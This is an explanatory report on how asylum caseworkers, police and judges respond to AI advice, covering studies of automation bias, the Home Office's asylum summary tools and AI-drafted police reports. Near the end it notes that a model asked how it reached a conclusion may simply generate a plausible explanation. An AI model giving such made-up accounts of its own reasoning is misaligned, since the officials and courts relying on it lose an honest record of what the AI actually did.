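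In the pathology experiment, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers expected this to make false confirmation worse, but the effect was weaker under time pressure. This result can be consistent with the finding that hurried people follow AI advice more, because the two experiments measured different things. People in a hurry may give the AI more weight whatever it says and spend less effort comparing its answer with their own. They would then over-rely on the AI more, but whether it agreed with them would matter less to them. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and a ten-second estimate is a poor model for assessing an asylum file. Agencies shouldn't rush their officers to protect them from false confirmation.

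A display that flags only disagreements will miss the cases where the officer and the AI agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier arithmetic, the officer and the accurate system that shared many of her mistakes agreed on 860 of 1,000 statements, and both were wrong on 180 of those. The display would flag the other 140 statements and give her no warning about the 180 shared mistakes. She would also soon learn that no flag meant the AI agreed with her, even if the screen never showed this explicitly.

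The agency could send a random sample of the files on which the two readings agree to a colleague who sees neither reading. A 5% sample would be 43 files, about nine of them misread by both readers. This wouldn't help the other 171 applicants whose files both misread, but it would show how often both readers are wrong, provided the colleague doesn't make the same mistake. The software can also show the officer which questions nobody asked, whether or not the readings agree. If both had read the two dates as a contradiction, asking "How many times did the police arrest you?" could still have exposed the error.

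### Remedies and their costs

#### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice, for example by recording a first reading. In the dermatology study, people who saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgment deferred to it more. Even physicians did this, particularly when the recommendation came with an explanation. An agency that skips the first reading would therefore weaken the protection that experience gives its officers.

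The likely drawback of answering before seeing the AI's advice is under-reliance. Participants in all six studies by Cabitza and colleagues answered first, and in most of the studies they were too reluctant to change their answers. None of those studies had a group that saw the AI's advice first, so we can't tell whether answering first caused the reluctance. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues also answered first but accepted 64% of the AI's corrections, so answering first doesn't necessarily make people stubborn.

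Forcing also takes time, though in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first needed only about a minute more per case. I think the extra time is justified when a finding could deprive someone of protection or liberty. It would be harder to justify for a routine check that a form is complete.

#### Training on known errors

General training doesn't seem to be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about language models, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. But the trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out. The physicians might have done even worse without the course, so the trial can't show the course's effect.

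Training officers on a particular system's known errors is more promising. A caseworker might work through practice files in which the AI misreads a date because the interpreter changed between interviews, see the right answer after each one, and learn to look for that pattern. The studies with feedback that Berger and colleagues identified give some reason for hope, as does the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, in which people using the balanced system learned to rely on it better over time. None of these studies tested this kind of training on officers.

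The training would need updating whenever the agency changed the model, since a new version may make different mistakes. Its designers would also have to choose carefully how many errors to include. If the AI is wrong in half of the practice files but only a tenth of real ones, officers may become too suspicious of it. Cabitza and colleagues sensibly recommend first finding out whether people more often follow bad advice or ignore good advice, because those who ignore good advice need to learn to trust the system more.

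#### Accuracy figures by type of case

An AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable it is on a particular file. In *Calibrating Reliance*, an AI that was right 80% of the time could have been much weaker on some kinds of image than others. Officers would know when to be more careful if they had accuracy figures for each type of case.

The closest test is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a score averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that did not see this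 information.

This is one of the few remedies with a measured benefit for professionals. But the physicians got the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light was based on other models' opinions, and if those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light would wrongly confirm it.

Because half of the recommendations were wrong, physicians could also have improved their scores just by becoming more suspicious of all of them. Suppose a warning makes people reject an additional 20% of the AI's wrong answers and an additional 10% of its right ones, and that either the person or the AI is right whenever they disagree. If the AI is wrong in 50 of 100 disagreements, people gain ten right answers and lose five. If it is wrong in only ten, they gain two and lose nine. An agency should therefore test such a warning at the error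 rate it expects in practice, and count how often officers reject good advice.

For asylum files, the agency would have to measure the AI's accuracy on practice files with known answers. It should give officers the counts behind each figure, for example "In 40 practice files with a change of interpreter, the AI misread 12." Counts make it harder to forget how common mistakes are. They also show how little evidence there is. With 12 errors in 40 files, the true error rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%.

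#### Written reasons

Sánchez supports a proposal that clinicians should record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. He does not measure whether this improves decisions, and a busy officer could easily write "AI reading more consistent with transcript" every time. The reason should therefore cite a line of the transcript or an answer from the applicant.

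The drawback of requiring a written reason depends on when the officer has to give one. Under the four-step procedure, she gives a reason only when she changes her reading, so keeping it is easier. That would discourage some wrong changes, but it could also lead officers to reject good advice more often, which was the more common mistake among the doctors Cabitza and colleagues studied. It would be better to require a reason after every disagreement, whichever reading she chooses. This also fits the "symmetry of burden of proof" that Jongsma and Sand proposed. A caseworker who keeps "one arrest" would then have to explain why the man's mother's house comes up in the second interview, and if she can't, she should ask him.

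## What officers and judges have done with AI advice

Most of the evidence on deference to AI comes from doctors and online volunteers. Like the doctors, police, lawyers and judges usually shift their judgments only slightly towards a machine's advice. But the officials in these studies mostly received a score or a recommendation, and few could compare their own interpretation of evidence with an AI system's.

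### Advice shown beside an official's own forecast

In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) had 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law follow almost the same steps as in a second reading. Participants read short profiles of defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate beside their own and could revise their answer. The researchers chose at random whether to attribute the same estimate to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the participant.

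They measured influence by how far people moved:

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate ÷ distance between their first estimate and the advice

Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and moves to 45% gives the advice a weight of 0.25. In the experiment, 79% of participants gave it a weight below one half. The algorithm had slightly more influence than the judge and much more than the survey. Police, paralegals and lawyers did not clearly differ, and too few judges took part to compare them with the other groups.

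Weight of advice measures how much advice influenced people, so these figures don't show whether they were right to change or keep their estimates. The profiles also contained only a few facts, such as age, charge and prior convictions. Participants who disagreed with the advice had no transcript to reread and nobody to question, so the experiment tests how officials respond to another number more than to another reading of the evidence.

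Participants' comments about algorithms were a poor guide to how they used the advice. One wrote that algorithms were not "super reliable for human behaviors" but changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Another wrote that algorithms are good but gave the advice no weight.

The kind of decision mattered too. In a separate experiment on sentencing, participants stayed closer to a two-year recommendation when it came from a probation officer or prosecutor than when it came from a judge or an algorithm. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people may accept an algorithm's forecast more readily than its judgment about punishment. Deciding whether someone is credible falls somewhere between making a forecast and judging punishment.

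### Judges and a bail recommendation

The best evidence from real decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose the bail hearings at which judges would see a risk assessment. The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

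In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the tool recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
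| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases when they couldn't see it and in about three-quarters when they could, a rise of less than six percentage points. The right-hand column alone therefore overstates how much the tool influenced them. Seeing the recommendation moved some decisions towards bail and others towards release, and the overall use of bail barely changed.

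Seeing the recommendation did not make the judges' decisions clearly more accurate. Following the tool in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judges, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. The researchers also tested a large language model as a replacement for the judge, and it did worse. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so that result may no longer hold.

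Judges who overrode this tool were therefore often right to do so. Pretrial tools in general are only moderately accurate. *Man and machine* cites a review in which six of them had AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later misbehaves than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *Man and machine* also reports that override rates are high and that tools have at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It finds little evidence on when overriding a tool improves a decision.

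#### How randomisation deals with missing outcomes

To count a judge's mistakes, a researcher has to know how each defendant would have behaved on a signature bond, but she can find out only for defendants who received one. This is called the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, but they may behave differently than they would have without the deposit.

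Random assignment gets round part of the problem. Suppose judges decide 1,000 invented cases without a score and 1,000 with one.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved well | 600 | 620 |
| Released and misbehaved | 150 | 140 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 240 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given bail would have behaved well. But chance alone decided who went into which group, so the total number who would behave well if released should be about the same in both. If that number is 700, judges wrongly imposed bail on 100 people without the score and 80 with it. If it is 800, the figures are 200 and 180. The difference is 20 either way. Judges with the score also released ten fewer people who misbehaved, so they made 30 fewer mistakes in total. In general:

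change in mistakes = change in releases that went badly − change in releases that went well

The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many mistakes either group made. The method works only if defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score, because knowing might change how they behave.

No judge had to follow the tool, so the trial had no group of cases decided by the score alone. But Ben-Michael and colleagues knew what the tool recommended in every case, and they worked out the best and worst results it could have had alone, given the outcomes they could see. Even within that range, the tool alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judges about missed court dates and new violent crime.

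An agency could use the same design to test second readings for safety inspectors, because it would eventually learn of an accident at a workplace that passed inspection. The design would work much less well for asylum claims. Randomisation can compensate when outcomes are visible after only one of the two decisions, but an asylum agency rarely learns whether an applicant told the truth, whichever way it decides.

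### Police and a score built from their own answers

Spain's VioGén system shows why a high rate of agreement between officers and software can be hard to interpret. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software calculates her risk of further violence. The risk level determines what protection the police give her. Officers could raise the calculated level but not lower it. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in its 2022 external audit that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases.

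Some of that may be extreme deference, but the officer interprets the evidence before the software produces a score. If she believes the man's threats were serious, she ticks the box for serious threats and the score rises, so it will often match her view. If she misunderstood the woman's account, the score reflects her misunderstanding. She also isn't allowed to lower the level, which hides every case in which she thought it was too high.

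A second reading avoids this problem only if the AI system works from the woman's statement. If it receives the completed questionnaire, it can correct errors in how the officer weighed her answers, but not errors in the answers themselves.

Officers' stated opinions of risk scores can be much less favourable than 95% agreement suggests. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 30 people in Britain, half of them police, to rate 13 uses of AI. Every group that rated individual risk assessment called it unacceptable and objected to the idea itself more than to how forces carry it out. The participants came largely from networks that work on racial bias, so they don't represent police in general.

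### Face matching

Face recognition software compares an image, often a still from a security camera, with a database of photographs and lists the people who look most similar. An investigator then decides whether any of them is the person in the image. She normally sees the software's candidates before forming her own view, and people are most likely to copy advice when they see it first.

The experiment described earlier showed that a randomly assigned similarity score can change how a face looks to people. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found a related effect. Volunteers saw pairs of faces with a label saying whether an earlier decision had judged them to be the same person or different people. The labels shifted the volunteers' own judgments, and it made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human. A second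 human who knows the first result is therefore not much of a safeguard.

In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home in front of his family after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a poor image of a man stealing watches. Before the arrest, police had put the photograph in a line-up and shown it to a security contractor, who picked him out. Her choice looked like independent confirmation, but she had seen only the same video, not the theft itself. She was also likely to pick Williams by mistake because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the thief. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

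In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest people solely because of a face recognition result or a line-up that directly followed one. The line-up restriction matters most here because it means police need evidence that did not come from the match, such as a phone record placing the suspect near the crime scene.

Professionals sometimes see a face recognition match as at least as strong as other evidence. In another of their experiments, Kennedy and colleagues asked the same 1,019 participants whether they would issue a search warrant after an identification that was "75% (probable)" certain. Support was about five percentage points higher for face recognition than for an anonymous informant, and about the same as for an eyewitness who had looked through mugshots. Some participants said they would probably issue the warrant despite doubting the software, including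 one who thought it could be racially biased. The stated certainty was the same for all three sources, so the experiment doesn't show how participants would judge a real match if they hadn't been told how reliable it was.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

An average rate of reliance on AI advice can hide differences in how readily officials trust different people. Selective adherence means following advice more often when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. For example, an officer might follow an AI system's advice to doubt applicants from one country but dismiss the same advice about applicants from elsewhere.

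*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments in the Netherlands in which participants decided whether to renew a teacher's contract after seeing a prediction about the teacher's performance. In one, with 904 participants, people followed negative advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. They did this as much with advice from a person as with advice from an algorithm.

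The pattern did not reappear among 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this may be because a recent scandal had made civil servants unusually alert to the danger. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Their explanation is plausible but untested. Civil servants might simply be less prone to selective adherence, or more careful when they know researchers are watching.

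A second reading could make selective adherence easier to hide, because the officer can truthfully say she considered the AI's view each time. An agency would notice selective adherence only by comparing how often officers accept the AI's corrections for different groups of applicants. The separate readings in the four-step procedure make this comparison possible.

### Officials who noticed faulty scores

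Some officials do tell good advice from bad. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score and decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with those the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

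They had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's records, so a low score could seem odd beside a serious report. The bail judges, too, had information that the tool lacked. This supports giving an officer the evidence along with the AI's conclusion, though less strongly than it may seem, because a "wrong" score here was one that differed from what the software was supposed to calculate. Even a properly calculated score could be mistaken about the child.

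### The Home Office's asylum tools

British asylum caseworkers use two AI tools. One summarises an applicant's interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. The other answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country by searching and summarising official policy notes. Neither gives a second opinion. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes their pilots, which ran between May and December 2024.

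| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Accuracy | Specialists rejected 9% of summaries | 5% of surveyed users were not confident in it |

The Home Office chose offices that were available and relied on caseworkers to log their own cases. Without random assignment, some of the time saved could reflect differences between the caseworkers. The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions from each group, and similar proportions passed its quality review. It concluded that neither tool had made decisions better or worse.

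For the summaries, that conclusion applies only to those that had already been checked. Specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot did not test what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty one.

The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing users. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed about the summaries felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak reassurance, because professionals' opinions of algorithms poorly matched their behaviour in the forecasting experiment.

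#### After the pilots

All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group. Both tools run on GPT-4o, now an old model.

Specialists no longer check every summary. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that they checked 203 between April and July 2026, or about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. Of the 203, 22% failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 summaries that went to a second stage failed there. Open Rights Group could not establish exactly what counted as a failure, so the specialists may have applied a stricter standard than in the pilot. These are the only published figures from routine use, and they provide no evidence that faulty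 summaries have become rarer.

The same investigation found that asylum decisions per month had fallen by about 42% compared with the same period in 2025, so the minutes saved in the pilot have not led to an obvious rise in output. The fall doesn't show that the tools slowed anyone down, since staffing or the mix of cases may have changed.

#### The legal opinion and the government's reply

In March 2026, barristers instructed by the campaign group Open Rights Group set out the legal risks in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. English law requires an asylum decision-maker to take everything material into account. The barristers argue that a caseworker who relies on an AI summary instead of the transcript may miss a relevant fact that the summary left out, which could make the decision unlawful. They also think it is probably unlawful not to tell applicants that AI is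 involved. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that applicants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary.

The barristers find it hard to see how a caseworker could save any time if she had to read the whole transcript carefully to check the summary. Given the time saved, they suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent.

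The pilot figures make this plausible but don't prove it. The tool saved 23 minutes, or 32% of the time spent reviewing transcripts, so caseworkers took about 72 minutes without it and about 49 with it. In 49 minutes a caseworker could read much of a transcript, perhaps using the summary to find her way around it faster, but she could also have skipped a third of it. A record of which pages caseworkers opened would help settle the question, but the Home Office has not published one.

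The barristers' criticism of the quality review is less convincing. They understood the review as a comparison of how many decisions had the same outcome in each group, but the Home Office describes it as an assessment of decision quality. Their broader criticism still holds, because the review did not measure whether the summaries had left out important facts.

This is an opinion commissioned by a campaign group, not a court judgment. A Home Office spokesperson, quoted by Newswav, replied that AI "will not decide asylum claims" and would help trained officials make faster, high-quality decisions. In October, the department added that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation and that it would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). At the time, the borders inspectorate was gathering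 information as it chose its next inspections. It had earlier found that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied".

#### Why a summary is not a second reading

In the invented case, the tool might summarise the two interviews as "The applicant gave inconsistent dates for his arrest (March and October)." The caseworker may then never read that police took him from a shop the first time and came to his mother's house the second. The summary gives her an interpretation of the evidence without the details she would need to question it.

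If an AI system made the same mistake in a second reading, she would already have read about the shop and the house herself. She might still make the mistake, but not because the AI had left something out. If only one of the two readings contained the mistake, she would see that they disagreed and go back to the transcript. With only a faulty summary, she would have nothing to compare it with, and so no warning of the mistake.

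The pilot summaries didn't show where in the transcript their information came from. The barristers suggest replacing them with an index that lists the paragraphs that mention, for example, torture. An index can also omit a paragraph, but a caseworker who uses one reads the applicant's own words. An agency that uses summaries should also leave them out of what it gives the AI for a second reading, because otherwise one omission could mislead both the officer and the AI.

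British immigration judges are officially allowed to use AI for something closer to a second reading. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that they may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to compare a decision with summaries of the evidence and arguments, and to point out anything the decision fails to address. The judge has already written her decision by then, just as an officer would have recorded her first reading. But she may also have used Copilot to summarise the case before the hearing, and then her decision isn't independent of it. Her instructions also forbid her to use AI for analysis, so she can ask it whether she dealt with the October arrest but not whether there were two arrests.

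### How these settings differ from medicine

Officials get feedback, but it is lopsided. The table shows which mistakes are likely to come back to them.

| Decision | Mistake that may come to light | Mistake that usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | A released defendant misses court | A defendant given bail would have behaved well without it |
| Protection from a violent partner | A woman rated low-risk reports another attack | A woman rated high-risk was never in danger |
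| Face match | Other evidence clears the suspect | The investigator passed over the real offender |
| Asylum | A tribunal overturns a refusal | An applicant who was granted asylum had invented his story |

A bail judge hears mostly about people she should not have released, which could make her harsher over time. An asylum caseworker's refusals can go to appeal but her grants don't, which might make her more lenient if anyone tells her the results. Even then, she learns only what a tribunal concluded, whereas a radiologist usually finds out whether the patient had cancer.

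The Dane County judges don't seem to have followed the tool to reduce their own responsibility, which Zuiderveen Borgesius warned officials might do. A judge is easiest to blame for releasing someone against the tool's advice, yet most of these judges' overrides were of this kind. When they saw the recommendation and departed from it, they released 162 people for whom the tool had recommended bail and imposed bail on only 70 for whom it had recommended release.

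Officers and judges have such different amounts of time that no single conclusion fits them all. A bail judge has to decide at the hearing, and an immigration judge has to decide within two weeks of the immigration hearing, while a caseworker may spend more than an hour on one transcript. The caseworker is best placed to go back to the evidence after disagreeing with the AI, provided her agency doesn't count that time as lost productivity.

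Officials do seem to share the reluctance that Cabitza and colleagues found among doctors, at least when the advice is a number. That reluctance may not extend to a language model's reading of a transcript. The bail tool gave judges a score and a recommendation, whereas a model can quote the applicant and explain fluently why he must have meant two arrests. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues often gave up correct answers when they saw apparent support of that kind.

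## Keeping the officer's record usable as evidence and data

If an agency keeps only the officer's final reading, nobody can later tell how much of it came from the AI. This matters to a court that wants to know what the officer noticed herself, and to engineers who use her findings to train or test another AI system.

### What a court loses

Suppose the caseworker writes only "The applicant gives inconsistent dates for one arrest" in the file. She may have seen the contradiction herself, or she may have understood the applicant to mean two arrests and changed her mind after seeing the AI's answer. A tribunal might well weigh these two cases differently. Unlike the AI system, she heard the applicant speak, so her first impression is evidence in its own right.

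ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that an Arizona court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, released a drink-driving suspect after an AI tool helped write the arresting trooper's statement. The statement said that every fact came from the officer's own account, but the trooper hadn't included that account. Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. In another case he found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about what the AI had contributed. The police force in that case knows of no other commissioner in the county who has raised this concern, so it may be his alone.

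An English case suggests how a fuller record can help. In *R v FGD*, the only prosecution witness in a rape trial had used AI to prepare answers for cross-examination. Mondaq's *A Witness's Own Use Of AI To Prepare For Cross-examination* explains that the defence argued nobody could now separate the witness's own evidence from somebody else's, and that the trial judge stopped the case. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 2026. According to Mondaq's *Your Witness, Or The Chatbot's?*, it mattered that the witness had given evidence years before using the AI, and that a clear record of the AI exchanges survived.

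The court was dealing with forbidden coaching of a witness, which differs from an officer's authorised use of AI. But a first reading and a stored second reading would give a court the same two things: an account from before the AI was involved and a record of what the AI contributed.

### How an AI's opinion becomes the answer key

Engineers call the answer attached to each training or test example a label. If they take their labels from officers' final readings, an earlier AI system's mistakes can pass into a new one:

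1. Police arrested an applicant twice. The caseworker reads the transcripts correctly, but the AI system sees a contradiction and she switches to its answer.
2. The agency stores "contradiction" as her finding and keeps neither earlier reading.
3. Engineers train a new model on thousands of stored findings. This file teaches it to treat two such dates as a contradiction.
4. They test the new model on other stored findings. When it repeats a mistake that an officer took from the old system, the test marks it as right.
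5. The agency tells its caseworkers how well the new model scored, and the next caseworker has more reason to give up a correct reading.

The earlier arithmetic shows how misleading such a test can be. The accurate AI system was right about 800 of 1,000 statements, and the officer's final readings were right about 793. She agreed with the system on 700 statements from the start and switched to its answer, rightly or wrongly, on another 163. Tested against her final readings, the system would therefore score 86%, although its true accuracy is 80%. The less accurate system, which was right only 60% of the time, would score 78%.

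A perfect model would do worse than the accurate system on this test. It would agree with the officer's final readings only when they were right, so it would score 79%, and an agency choosing between the two would keep the old system. Testing against her first readings removes the old system's advantage, but both would then score 70%. To tell which is better, the agency needs files with known answers.

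#### Experiments with people who label data

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured this effect among 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Workers who saw suggestions from a language model were no faster than those who didn't, but they felt more confident. They adopted the suggestions so often that their labels as a whole came to resemble the model's.

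The researchers then used the labels to grade the models by F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the items a model marks that belong in a category with the share of the category's items that it finds. On some labels, a model's F1 score was as much as 0.56 higher when the answer key came from people who had seen model suggestions than when it came from people working alone, though an increase that large was not typical.

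Subjective tasks have no certain answers, so the shift doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The crowdworkers also saw the suggestions before answering. Officers who commit to a first reading before seeing the AI's answer would probably shift less, but their final readings would still favour the AI whenever they adopted its answer.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text in several languages, followed an order much closer to a second reading. Annotators made their own judgments before seeing the model's, and an expert later reviewed a set of items focused on disagreements. The model caught some things people overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which implied that the speaker was vegetarian.

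This arrangement provides some benefit from the model while keeping the independent labels. But when the person and the model make the same mistake, the review may miss it, and a later test will then score the model's answer as correct. An agency would still need the random sample, proposed earlier, of files on which the two agreed.

### When the AI writes first

When software drafts a police report, the AI writes first and the officer checks its work, which reverses the order of a second opinion. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also dominates the American market for body cameras. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how it works. An officer selects a body-camera recording, the software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript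 into a first-person narrative with gaps for missing details. The officer fills the gaps, edits the text and swears that it is true.

Mistakes can enter an AI-written report when the software transcribes the audio or when the model writes the narrative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) rejects a detective's claim that everything in such a report "was heard", because the model infers a story from the transcript and can combine unrelated parts of it.

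Some documented errors are harmless. A film playing in the background in Utah led one tool to report that an officer had turned into a frog. Other errors could damage a case. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test in which Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden gun had previously threatened a woman's life. On the recording, she had said that there were no threats. *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025) describes an otherwise excellent report, seen by the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office in Seattle, that mentioned an officer who had never been at the scene.

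An officer's review won't reliably remove such errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers edited prewritten reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. These officers had no training in editing AI text, and they may take more care with real cases. However, they knew their task was to find mistakes.

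According to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026), Phoenix police began a three-month trial of Draft One in October 2026 in which every draft contains a deliberate error that the officer must find before signing. Finding the error shows that the officer read at least part of the draft. But Axon's planted errors can be as obvious as a mention of a flying squirrel, and an officer who removes one may still miss a threat that the software invented.

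#### The objections to AI drafts

Stanley's main objection is that an AI summary of the video doesn't give the court a second source of evidence, as a report written from the officer's memory would. Memory and video each contain things the other lacks. Reading the summary may also alter what the officer remembers, and she might even justify a search with something the microphone picked up but she never heard.

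Ferguson contrasts a narrow view of the police report, as a tool for processing a case, with a broader view of it as a means of accountability. In Stanley's summary of his argument, having to write down the reasons for a stop or a search reminds officers of the limits on their power. Vagle adds in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that police can use AI tools, knowingly or not, to avoid answering for mistakes.

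These effects are plausible, but the arguments for them rest more on general research about memory and automation than on comparisons of officers with and without the software. These arguments apply much less to second readings, because the officer has already recalled the event and given her reasons before she sees the AI's answer.

#### Whether drafting saves time

The case for these tools is that many officers spend more than two hours a day on reports, and forces are short of staff. According to *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, a 2026 Turkish news report from DonanımHaber, Axon says that 600 American departments use Draft One and that it has saved about 300,000 hours over 600,000 reports. That would be half an hour per report, but the figure comes from customer surveys.

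The only randomised trial that the California committee knew of in 2025 found that AI made no measurable difference to the time officers spent on reports. This is likely because, as Green notes, many forces already have report templates and officers using the AI still have to enter a lot of data. The trial covered one department and an early version of the software, so a newer version might do better. Phoenix will measure writing time, overtime and response times, but its published list of measures does not include the accuracy of the reports.

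### Laws on drafts and disclosure

A saved draft would at least show what the officer changed. The digital-rights group EFF found in 2025 that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. Officers pasted the text into their reports, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. Stanley quotes an Axon executive telling prosecutors that this was "by design", because the company wanted to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

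Axon told Ars Technica, in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that police have long kept only the final report and that its system records each use of Draft One. The comparison with older practice is weak because an officer who revises her own draft wrote every version, so losing the early ones doesn't hide who wrote the report.

California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the state's Penal Code (text on FindLaw), requires agencies to keep the first AI draft of a police report for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings went into it. The report must name the AI program, carry a prominent notice that AI was used and include the officer's signed confirmation that the facts are true. The public defenders who sponsored the bill said that Draft One could already do all this with a change of settings, which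 is hard to reconcile with what EFF found about drafts.

Even under the law, the saved draft can't show whether an officer left a sentence unchanged because it matched her memory or because she overlooked it, since she never recorded what she remembered beforehand. The law covers only tools that write report narratives, so it would not cover a system that analyzes a transcript and produces a reading that differs from the officer's. A California agency introducing such second readings would need its own rules for keeping them.

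Other authorities have stopped the practice for now. King County's prosecutors have refused AI-assisted narratives since 2024. Mahony's *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software* reports that Connecticut's chief state's attorney imposed a moratorium on using AI to write criminal reports. The State of Connecticut says he was particularly worried that software would attribute words to the wrong speaker. Infobae's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales* (2026) reports that police in England and Wales told officers in June 2026 to stop using AI to write documents for the courts, though they may still use it to search video.

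### A record with five fields

For second readings, the software could keep the record below. The example continues the invented asylum case.

| Field | What the software stores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | Recordings and transcripts, with the date of each | Both interviews, and a third in which he answers "Twice" when asked how many times police arrested him |
| First reading | The finding, supporting lines, confidence and time of locking | "One arrest, inconsistent dates. Fairly sure." Locked 10:42 |
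| Second reading | The full output, exact model version, full prompt, list of files sent and time shown | "Probably two arrests." Shown 10:45 |
| Final reading | The finding and time | "Two arrests." Recorded the next day at 14:10 |
| Reason for keeping or changing the reading | A line of evidence or a new answer | "He confirmed two arrests and described the second." |

The two timestamps from the first day show that the caseworker recorded her own reading before she saw the AI's answer. The software should set timestamps automatically and add any correction as a new entry, so that nobody can change the first reading undetected.

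Keeping the prompt matters because a leading question can produce a misleading answer. In *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, Thorne describes allegations that a detective in Derbyshire told a chatbot to write case papers in ways meant to influence charging decisions. The investigation continues and nobody has brought charges. Such instructions would be visible in a stored prompt but not in the finished document.

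The agency should also keep the output itself, since the same model may produce a different answer next time. If an officer runs it three times, the record should contain all three answers. Asking the model afterwards how it reached its conclusion is no substitute for this record because, as Thorne points out, the model may simply generate a plausible explanation.

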